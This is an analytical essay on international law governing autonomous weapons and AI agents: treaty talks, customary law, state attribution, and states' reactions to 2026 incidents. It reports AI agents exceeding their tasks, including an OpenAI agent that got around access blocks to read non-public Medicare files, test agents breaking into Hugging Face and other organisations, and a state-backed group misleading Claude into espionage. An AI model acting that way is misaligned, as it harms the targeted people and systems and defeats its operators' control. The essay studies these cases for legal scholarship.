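The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It proposes to ban those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to certain kinds of target and certain situations, limit the area and duration of their use, and require human supervision.

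Suppose Norland, the invented state from earlier examples, releases twenty loitering munitions over a stretch of road. For two hours they are to destroy any tank they recognise, and nobody confirms the individual targets. American policy would allow this if senior officials had approved the weapon and the commander had good reason to expect it to hit only tanks. Russia would require only that the attack comply with the ordinary rules of targeting. China's definition would not cover the munitions if Norland could recall them. The Red Cross could also accept the attack, because tanks are military objects, but only if no civilians were on the road and Norland's troops could supervise the munitions and switch them off.

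If Norland instead programmed the munitions to search for soldiers, the Red Cross proposal would forbid the attack, but the result under the other three positions would not change.

### The vote in New York

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution passed by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. Support fell to 156 votes in 2025, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025).

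On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International. The United States was not among the five opponents in 2023.

The resolutions have become more ambitious. In 2025 the UN General Assembly called for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the committee called on states to "advance to negotiations".

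### The conference in Geneva

Those negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty to which states added the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Support for talks had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft text, and by August 2026 more than 70 had said so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

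The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiation. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text grew weaker overnight as the majority tried to win over both countries. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

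The parties agreed that experts would spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. The new task goes a little further than the experts' previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

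One argument in Geneva was over whether the new instrument would restate existing law or add to it. According to Løvold, a draft from earlier in the week suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". If states adopt a duty of human control as a codification, they will be acknowledging that custom already contains it, while presenting it as a new rule would imply that custom does not. The November mandate does not settle which they will do.

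### Is human control already a legal duty?

The best evidence for a customary duty of human control is a set of guiding principles that the convention's parties, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted by consensus in 2019. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". But responsibility is not the same as control, since Norland's commander could be held responsible for the attack on the road without having seen any of the targets beforehand.

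The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons are weaker evidence of custom than their large majorities suggest, because they mainly show that states want to negotiate. Even the Assembly's resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not establish a customary ban. Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. That is a good reason to write new rules, but it weakens the claim that customary law already includes a rule on these weapons.

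Military practice does not settle whether a customary rule exists. Most armies still have people choose the targets in attacks on humans, but they may do so because they think the law requires it, or because they distrust the software and fear hitting their own troops. Under the *Lotus* test, only restraint based on a sense of legal duty would count towards a customary rule.

Supporters of a ban also appeal to the Martens clause and its "dictates of public conscience". Løvold cites a survey from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for an international treaty to control AI weapons, in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported such a treaty. The survey shows that the idea is popular, but people may answer differently when requiring a human decision would mean deaths on their own side, as many Americans did in the experiments on nuclear weapons.

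No general permission has formed either. No government has publicly acknowledged a deliberate autonomous attack on people and claimed a right to carry it out. The Pentagon's manual relies only on the absence of a prohibition.

Customary law therefore includes neither a separate duty of human control nor a general permission to do without it. The principles of distinction and proportionality still apply, and they require some control in practice. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot direct it only at military targets. How much control is needed depends on the weapon and where the commander uses it, and the commander may not have to approve every target.

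If a stricter duty formed, Russia would have the clearest claim to be a persistent objector. It voted against the first resolution in 2023, explained its vote in the committee, and has kept arguing that existing law is enough. The United States has a less consistent record because it moved into opposition only later. Both governments would also have to reject the duty itself. A vote against starting negotiations does not clearly do that, because a government may dislike the forum or the timetable.

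Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel could also prevent the duty from forming at all, because all three develop advanced weapons and could claim to be specially affected. But states that expect to be attacked with autonomous weapons could make the same claim, and many of them may want the duty.

A state that objected to the new rule would still be bound by the older principles. Russia, for example, might not be required to have a person approve each attack, but it would still be responsible for launching a weapon that could not distinguish a tank from a bus.

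## AI agents: whose conduct counts, and how states have reacted

Armies decide whether to launch autonomous weapons, so practice with those weapons is state practice, but most advanced AI agents belong to companies. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems, including a government's, without anyone at the companies intending it. Since only states make customary law, the legal effect of such an incident depends first on whether it is attributable to a state.

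### When an act belongs to a state

The International Law Commission set out the tests in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply most of their rules on attribution as custom. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Under Article 4, a state is always responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its armed forces, ministries, courts and regional governments. Article 5 adds people and companies to which the law has given governmental powers, for example a security firm that guards prisoners. A company that only sells software to a ministry has no such powers. Under Article 7, a state cannot escape responsibility by showing that its officials exceeded their orders. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers had demanded money from a French citizen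 and shot him when he did not pay. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their military position to commit these acts.

Private people act for a state under Article 8 if they follow its instructions, or if it directs or controls what they do. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. The United States had financed, trained and armed the rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice declined in 2007 to adopt it for state responsibility.

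Article 11 covers a state that later acknowledges and adopts private conduct as its own. Merely welcoming the conduct is not enough. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, apparently without government orders. Iran's leader then endorsed the occupation and decided to keep the hostages, and the court held in 1980 that this had turned the occupation into an act of the state.

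None of these articles mentions software that makes its own decisions. The simplest approach is to treat an AI agent as equipment and attribute its acts to whoever runs it. A defence ministry could not then deny responsibility for an intrusion on the grounds that the agent had picked the target.

Other legal tests are harder to apply to agents. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines the rule that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The rule assumes that people make the decisions that lead to the harm, and the paper argues that it breaks down when a civilian hacker gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work out the attack. Attribution avoids this problem for a state's own organs, because their status alone makes their conduct the state's. The problem could return under Article 8 if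 a government gave a private group a vague goal and the group's agent chose the victims, since it would be hard to show that the government had instructed or controlled that particular attack.

### The duty to restrain others

A state may be at fault for failing to stop an act it did not commit. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the ship captured or destroyed more than sixty Union merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain had not used due diligence to prevent this, and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other British-built ships. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage that fumes from a private company's smelter had done to land in Washington State.

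Both cases rested partly on special agreements between the two governments, which limits how far they apply to other disputes. But they show that a company's private status does not always protect its home state.

Due diligence requires a state that knows of a danger, or has good reason to know of it, to take the steps reasonably open to it, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. According to an article in Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take such care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign governments, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. The word "arguably" is justified because several governments doubt that custom contains a due diligence rule for cyber operations.

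### A state agency's agent exceeds its orders

A British government body has already lost control of AI agents it was running. According to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi 2026), the AI Security Institute, the part of Britain's science ministry that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, disclosed in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during cyber tests involving real external systems.

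The AI Security Institute had given the agents internet access to give them the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the agents took "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

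Attribution would be straightforward because the institute is an organ of the British state and Article 7 covers conduct that goes beyond instructions. It makes no difference that American companies built the models.

A breach would be much harder to prove. The affected people or systems would have to be in another country, and that country would have to identify a rule that protected them. Britain denies that a remote intrusion is unlawful merely because it infringes sovereignty. It accepts the ban on coercive intervention, but an agent that departs from its assigned task is not clearly coercing anyone.

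Whether a state can break the law by accident depends on the rule in question, because the articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of intent. Intervention probably requires some intention to coerce. It is less clear whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem asks what would follow if an AI model that a state used for its own defence mounted an operation against another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She assumes for argument's sake that respect for sovereignty is a binding obligation. Following the *Tallinn Manual*, she says a state can breach it either by infringing another state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to that state's government.

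In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, Haataja argues that autonomy makes violations more likely because AI tools can have unpredictable effects. A state may lawfully use such tools if the effects stay within its own territory or jurisdiction. If the effects spread to another state, Haataja warns, they can amount to an unlawful use of force unless the state using the tools was acting in self-defence.

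Suppose Norland's cyber agency orders an AI agent to block an attack on the country's banks. The agent traces the attack to a server in a neighbouring country and disables it, which also stops a hospital there from admitting patients. The act still counts as Norland's, even though nobody in Norland approved it, and the loss of the hospital's systems gives the neighbour a much stronger complaint than an intrusion that did no damage.

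Norland's next statement matters more for custom. If it calls the episode a malfunction and offers compensation, it claims no right to do what the agent did. A claim that defensive agents may pursue attackers into any country would be a first step towards a permissive rule. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to reduce the problem by building agents that obey a treaty's terms, so that a state could guarantee their compliance in advance.

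### A state-backed group uses a commercial model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had misled Anthropic's Claude model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few key points. Few of the intrusions succeeded. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls the campaign the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind.

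"State-sponsored" is a threat-intelligence term that does not correspond to any of the legal tests. If the hackers were serving officers, China would be responsible for their conduct because they would be acting as part of a state organ. Saito and colleagues mention a simpler example of this, in which Microsoft found that a Russian military intelligence unit had used language models for research and routine programming. If the hackers were contractors, somebody would have to show that Chinese officials had instructed them or controlled the operation. Funding and general encouragement would not be enough to make China responsible, just as they did not make the United States responsible for the Nicaraguan rebels' abuses.

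All of this still applies even though the model does a large share of the work. But investigators may have a harder time finding evidence, because a group that needs fewer people leaves behind fewer orders and conversations.

Anthropic's part in the campaign is not attributable to China or the United States, because Anthropic was a private supplier whose customers had deceived it. It said it had closed their accounts and informed the authorities. Its finding about who was responsible is a private opinion. If a government adopted that finding in a protest and named the rule it says China broke, the protest would be state practice. Without a protest, or an acknowledgement from the state behind the operation, the campaign contributes as little to custom as other secret hacking.

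### Companies' agents break in during tests

No hostile government was behind the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Van Benthem also lists a German website that a group of OpenAI agents took over in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes the first three, in which a model compromised three organisations because of a misunderstanding about whether the test environment had internet access. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

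The companies were running their own tests. The break-ins are not acts of the United States unless the US government directed those tests or later adopted the break-ins as its own.

The case that came closest to a dispute between states began on 18 June, when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research Australian spending on medicines. The agent was repeatedly blocked from the information it was looking for and found a way around the blocks. It got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the government both said it took no patient records.

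*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell Australia. OpenAI emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later, according to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's silence over the summer has no legal meaning because the government did not know there was anything to protest.

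### How Australia responded

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, after phoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), Albanese said he had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", and he called the way the company had notified the government unacceptable. He also promised "legal consequences", though Hall notes in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that it was not clear what these would be.

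Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the agent to somebody climbing a fence that was not particularly high. He called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable" and said OpenAI had never asked the agent to do it. An inquiry would consider whether Australia could bring criminal charges against the company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

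The ministers directed all these complaints at a company. Neither Hall nor the ABC News reports mention any claim that the United States was responsible or that anyone had broken international law. A minister may have said more in a full transcript or a private diplomatic message, so this evidence covers only the complaints that reached the press.

*Australia's OEWG non-paper*, which its foreign ministry (DFAT) wrote for the UN cyber talks, works through hypothetical cases in which one state harms another by digital means. In these cases, the injured state could invoke the other's responsibility and demand that it stop and make reparation. That reasoning starts with conduct by a state, and OpenAI is not a state. The contrast between the non-paper and Australia's reaction to this break-in is therefore weak evidence that Australia thinks such a break-in is lawful when a government carries it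 out.

Australia could have accused the United States of failing to exercise due diligence, but the case would have been difficult. Australia would have had to show that in June American officials knew, or should have known, that companies' test agents were likely to break into foreign systems. Even OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach, and the attack on Hugging Face was still a month away. A similar claim about a 2027 break-in would be stronger, because no government can now say the danger is unknown.

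The US government would also find it hard to argue that it lacks the means to act. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, which in effect shut the models down for every customer. A government that can issue such an order can presumably also impose rules on testing.

Politics may explain part of Australia's restraint. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Hall that Australia wanted OpenAI in the country, so the government and the company should be able to settle the matter. An allied government that hopes for investment has good reason to blame the company rather than the U.S. government.

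Australia turned to its own law instead. On 10 November Albanese accepted all eighteen recommendations of an official review and announced a new regulator with power to fine AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the main recommendations. The government is to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a fixed time, and creating a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

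The government has said OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. It is unclear whether the breach broke Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

The *Lotus* judgment gives Australia fairly good authority for applying such an offence to an American company. Turkey could try the French officer because his mistake caused harm on a Turkish ship, and an agent running on a server in California can similarly have effects in Canberra.

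National laws are state practice, so this legislation could matter more for custom than the ministers' complaints. By itself, though, it would show only what Australia requires of companies. To support a customary duty of due diligence, Australia would also have to say that international law obliges every state to regulate its AI developers, and other governments would have to agree.

### Reactions elsewhere

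The other public official reactions also did not address international law. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, responded to the attack on Hugging Face with a notice about the opportunities and risks of AI agents. In November, California sued OpenAI over the same attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. California's government is an organ of the United States for purposes of attribution, but its lawsuit concerns a company's safeguards rather than what states owe one another.

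On the day Albanese spoke, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. The speakers included Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the head of Hugging Face, and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and Altman also wanted fast and accurate reporting. None of these speakers represented a state, though their proposals may influence governments.

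The governments talked mainly about future policy. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, France asked states to write common rules through the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary said governments must make sure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent. Russia wanted each state to decide how to keep AI under human control. The American representative said fast progress was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance.

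Britain's statement comes closest to describing a duty, but a minister who says governments "must" do something may only be recommending it. No speaker in Xinhua's account accused a state of breaking an existing rule.

### Does a company's refusal count?

Some AI companies restrict how customers may use their models, and these limits can be stricter than anything governments have agreed. Under Conclusion 4(3) of the International Law Commission's 2018 text, such limits cannot themselves create custom, but they may be relevant to assessing what states have done. The Commission explains that private bodies can prompt state action or keep a record of it, as the Red Cross does with military manuals.

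Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests how far this indirect effect reaches. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

Anthropic's refusal would be poor evidence of a legal duty even if a state had made it, because it rested on an engineering judgement that could change with the next model. Amodei said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

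The Pentagon's response, unlike Anthropic's refusal, is the conduct of a state. It does not by itself show that the United States believes it has a right to use the weapons that Anthropic would not support, because a government can reject a supplier's limits for several reasons. It may think the conduct is lawful and want to keep the option. It may think the conduct is unlawful but object to a contractor enforcing the law against it. Or it may have no settled legal view and dislike depending on a supplier that can refuse.

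The Pentagon's public explanation fits the second and third reasons better than the first. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". That phrase does not specify which purposes are lawful, and Parnell did not say whether he meant American or international law. The Pentagon's law of war manual is much better evidence of the American legal view on autonomous weapons, because it addresses the legal question directly.

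The courts did not decide that question either. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

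Both judgments count as American state practice, but they concern free speech and procurement under American law. They don't support a customary rule on autonomous weapons, because the judges didn't say what international law requires of a state that uses such weapons.

A supplier's limit could have more effect if a government wrote it into a contract because it thought the law already required it. But a contract's wording can easily avoid that result, as in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, part of which the company published in early 2026. One clause bars the department from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could sign this without conceding that any law requires human control.

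## What the past cases predict for AI agents

Governments have said very little about what international law requires of AI agents, so forecasts have to draw on what happened with earlier weapons. Three writers have offered theories of why states accept limits on some weapons and reject them on others. Each theory explains several past cases but fails to explain at least one important one.

### The usefulness of the weapon

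Royse (1928), in *Aërial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare*, argued that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. He applied this to the bomber after studying the two Hague peace conferences in detail. He thought danger to civilians was unlikely to stop states from making full use of aircraft, and that the hope of winning by breaking an enemy's morale would probably lead to terror bombing. His predictions proved correct in the Second World War, which began eleven years later.

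His rule also fits most cases of early restraint, in which states gave up weapons they did not much want. Anti-personnel landmines are a less clear case. Armies had laid millions of them, yet more than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, however, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, which had made mines seem useful to them again.

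Poison gas is harder for Royse to explain. In the Second World War Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, and never used it in battle. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but a theory based on effectiveness alone would not have predicted it. The theory also becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon was ineffective is that states agreed to ban it. A fair test has to judge a weapon's usefulness before anyone knows what happened to the rule.

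### Watts's six traits

Watts surveyed thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and identified six traits that affect whether states will accept rules on them. He thinks effectiveness may matter most, and divides it into two kinds. Some weapons reach enemies that earlier weapons could not, as flamethrowers did with soldiers in bunkers. States have limited the use of incendiary weapons near civilians but kept them for attacking troops. Other weapons can decide a war, and Watts expects any new weapon as decisive as the atomic bomb to be just as hard to regulate.

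A weapon's novelty is less helpful for predicting whether states will accept limits on it. States accepted early limits on bombing from balloons but resisted early limits on submarines. Watts draws on the historian Robert O'Connell, who found that armed forces readily accept a new weapon that resembles older ones, such as a missile that does the work of a catapult, and distrust one that doesn't. Deployment, meaning how far armies have already bought a weapon and built it into their operations, is a clearer guide. States have sometimes banned weapons that few armies had fielded, but for common weapons they have usually accepted only limits on use, at least until after decades of campaigning.

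Medical compatibility is whether army doctors can treat the wounds a weapon causes. Surgeons use X-rays to find metal fragments, and in 1980 states readily banned weapons whose main effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Disruptiveness is a weapon's capacity to upset the existing order. A church council banned the crossbow in 1139, which Watts explains as an attempt to protect mounted nobles from cheap archers, but the ban failed. Britain also failed in its attempts to abolish the submarine, which threatened its naval supremacy. The last trait is notoriety, which landmines gained through years of campaigning, and most states then banned them even though they were common and useful.

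The list fits drones and cyber operations well. Both let states reach distant enemies, many states have adopted them, and neither is specifically banned. But it is easy to interpret the traits to fit a known result. Watts treats blinding lasers as resistant to regulation when he discusses novelty, and as successfully regulated when he discusses deployment. Poison was disruptive, so it should have resisted regulation, yet bans on it are among the oldest and most widely accepted. He suggests that poison disrupted politics, through assassination, rather than battle. That may be right, but someone who did not already know about the ban would have had little reason to draw the distinction.

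Watts's thirteen weapons are also too few to test his traits, since six traits can combine in 64 ways even if each is only present or absent. He concedes that politics, religion, timing and personalities may matter more than the weapon. He also accepts that a weapon can be hard to ban while limits on how armies use it still work, which is probably his most useful point for AI agents.

### Early rules and military habits

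When states write a rule might matter as well as the weapon's traits. Rules written before a weapon is widely used could stay vague and then fail in war. The balloon declarations, the 1899 ban on gas shells and the term "undefended" all support this. Nobody adapted that term to aircraft before cities were attacked from the air.

Vague terms are dangerous, but waiting for more experience with a weapon does not reliably make them clearer. Governments rewrote the submarine rules in 1930, after a world war's experience of U-boats, yet they still did not define "merchant vessel", and navies still broke the rules on a vast scale. By contrast, states banned blinding lasers early and in precise terms, and they have not openly broken the ban, though no army has had much reason to.

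In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro found that military culture explains states' restraint better than public hatred of a weapon or leaders' fear of the political consequences of escalation. By military culture he meant the kind of war that a service believes in and prepares to fight. A service will treat an accident as a reason to begin using a forbidden method if it favours that method, but will let the accident pass if it dislikes the method.

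Germany's submarine force had prepared to attack merchant ships, while the Royal Navy gave priority to its battleships and was slower to use its submarines that way. The Royal Air Force had organized itself around bombing. When German aircraft bombed London on 24 August 1940, apparently by mistake, British aircraft attacked Berlin the next night. Armies on both sides disliked gas because it slowed their own advance and burdened their supply lines. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship loaded with mustard gas at Bari, in Italy. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side responded by starting gas warfare.

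Legro's cases suggest that careful drafting does not ensure that states will follow a rule. The submarine rules were the most detailed of the three but broke down within weeks, while the much looser gas ban held between Germany and the Western Allies.

Military culture also fails to predict some decisions. In 1940 Britain was ready to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed, regardless of its army's view of the weapon. The United States had trained its submarines mainly to attack warships, but ordered them to attack merchant ships on its first day in the war. Military culture seems to matter most when a government still has an acceptable alternative.

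All three theories also rely on a small and skewed set of cases. Lawyers and historians study the weapons that somebody tried to ban, and rarely the machine gun or the tank, which states adopted with little legal argument. The cases are not independent either. The delegates at Washington in 1922 had the *Lusitania* in mind, and the 1925 gas protocol was a response to Ypres. Because there are so few cases, and most of the theorists already knew how they ended, nobody can derive reliable probabilities from them.

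### The six traits applied to AI agents

For an armed force or an intelligence service, the most obvious offensive use of an AI agent is to break into other people's computers. The agent provides access, the first kind of effectiveness in Watts's list. One team can use agents to probe many networks at once, as the Chinese state-sponsored group did in 2025. It is much less certain that agents can decide a war, since no cyber operation has yet done so. But access alone was enough to keep states from banning aircraft and submarines, so the effectiveness of agents makes a ban on them much less likely.

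Military hackers see an AI agent as a faster version of tools already in use, which makes it easy to accept, but diplomats have more trouble classifying it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises governments on arms control, observes in *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* that the overlap between AI and cyber security does not fit clearly into the UN's cyber framework. That framework covers threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and technical assistance.

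A ban on possessing AI agents is less likely because companies already sell them to ordinary customers and governments use the same products. Limits on use are still possible, but they can weaken as armies gain confidence. The ICRC (2026) describes this happening with autonomous weapons. Armed forces have generally used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but states have begun to loosen the limits on locations and targets.

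Medical compatibility hardly applies to AI agents, because software doesn't wound people directly. But the reasoning behind it does apply to attacks on hospitals. States objected to undetectable fragments partly because they made wounds harder for surgeons to treat, and an agent that disables a hospital hinders every surgeon there. Watts did not make this argument, but it suggests that a ban on using agents to attack hospitals would meet less resistance than a general ban.

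Agents are also disruptive because they let a small team do work that once required a large and expensive service, which threatens the lead of the states that have one. Those states may want to restrict others' access, as the nobles did with the crossbow, but Watts finds that such efforts nearly always fail. For now, though, the states with the largest cyber forces also have many of the best models, so agents may at first strengthen those states' lead.

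Notoriety is the hardest trait to judge. The break-ins of 2026 embarrassed several companies and led Australia to promise a regulator. But they produced nothing like the photographs of amputees that helped the campaign against landmines, and stolen or altered files are hard to photograph. A failure that killed patients could change this quickly.

On balance, the past cases suggest that a ban on AI agents as such is unlikely. Limits on what agents may attack are harder to rule out, because they would leave states with most of the access they want.

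### Where the analogy weakens

Unlike a submarine or a gas shell, an AI agent is general-purpose. The same model can book travel, repair software and look for a way into a power station, so a ban on possessing it would be absurd. Chemicals posed a similar problem, which the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention solved by defining a weapon partly by its purpose. Factories may make chlorine for water treatment but not for attacking people. Inspectors can compare a factory's declared stocks with its customers' needs, but a model leaves no stockpile to measure. States are therefore more likely to regulate how AI agents are used than to ban them, though rules about use are harder to check.

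Only states can make custom, so private development slows its growth. UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) points out that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* proposes voluntary guidelines for these companies, which also cover testing and support after a sale. Most governments will buy military AI rather than build it, and Argüello (2026) warns that importing the software could make them dependent on its suppliers. But a few companies are easier to supervise than many armies, as long as their home states choose to do it. Large chemical firms, for example, supported the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted inspections of their plants.

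AI models are easy to copy, which makes restraint less reliable. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run another copy without building a factory. Training the strongest models still takes large data centres that outsiders can see, but a theft or public release can spread the trained model in hours. In the earlier calculation about secret use, this lowers the chance of detection and raises the temptation to cheat. Easy copying also means that many states will soon have practice of their own, which could help a rule become general if they were willing to talk about it.

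Detailed rules are poorly suited to AI agents because the technology is improving rapidly. A limit based on what models can do this year may, within two years, cover every commercial product or no system that matters. Rapid improvement also makes restraint less reliable when it depends on a weapon having little military value. States banned gas shells sixteen years before trench warfare made them useful, but an AI agent could become useful between two rounds of talks. States therefore have reason to prefer broad principles, which last longer but leave more room for disagreement about what they require.

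The last difference, the ability to act beyond instructions, may be the most favourable to regulation. Governments disliked germ weapons partly because the germs could infect their own troops, and an agent that ignores its limits also endangers its owner. Naval mines offer a close precedent. After the Russo-Japanese War, drifting mines kept sinking boats, and China told the 1907 Hague conference that they had killed more than 500 of its people. The conference agreed that a floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the ship that laid it loses control of it. The *San Remo Manual* still includes that limit. A duty to build agents that stop when their operators lose contact with them would follow the same logic, and states would give up little that they want to keep.

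### Rules without treaties

According to *From treaty to custom*, states normally made the law of armed conflict at diplomatic conferences from 1864 to 1977, usually with the Red Cross supplying the initiative and expertise. Yahli Shereshevsky, in *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies*, thinks this will now rarely work for new military technology, because a few states own most of it and their interests differ too much from everyone else's for a treaty to succeed. States, experts and humanitarian groups therefore turn to informal law-making. They publish manuals, policy papers and political declarations to argue for their own readings of existing treaties and custom.

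Events since 2022 have mostly supported Shereshevsky. The 2026 conference in Geneva put off deciding whether an instrument on autonomous weapons would be binding, while more than fifty states have endorsed the American political declaration on military AI. But he sees two obstacles to the informal route. Governments do not yet know how they will use the new technology, so they are unsure which rules would suit them, and outsiders struggle to get accurate information about it. Both obstacles apply strongly to AI agents. Armies may have little interest in a manual, however clear and sensible, if the experts who wrote it could not see how armies use agents.

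Treaties can still be useful even if his argument is right. The treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons went ahead without the main military powers. They bind their members and may change what other states think is acceptable, but neither has created customary law that binds the states that stayed out.

The cyber talks are the obvious model for an informal approach. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) examines what the UN's work on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace can teach the discussion of military AI. It covers where the two fields converge, as well as cooperation, accountability and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information so that states do not misread each other. The comparison makes sense because many AI agents will operate in the networks that the cyber norms cover.

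The record of those norms suggests modest expectations. Ten years after experts recommended them, the 2025 final report of the UN's Open-Ended Working Group, which was open to all member states, still described them as voluntary and non-binding. It also repeated that states could develop more norms over time. States could add one on AI agents without a new treaty, but only if no government blocked it.

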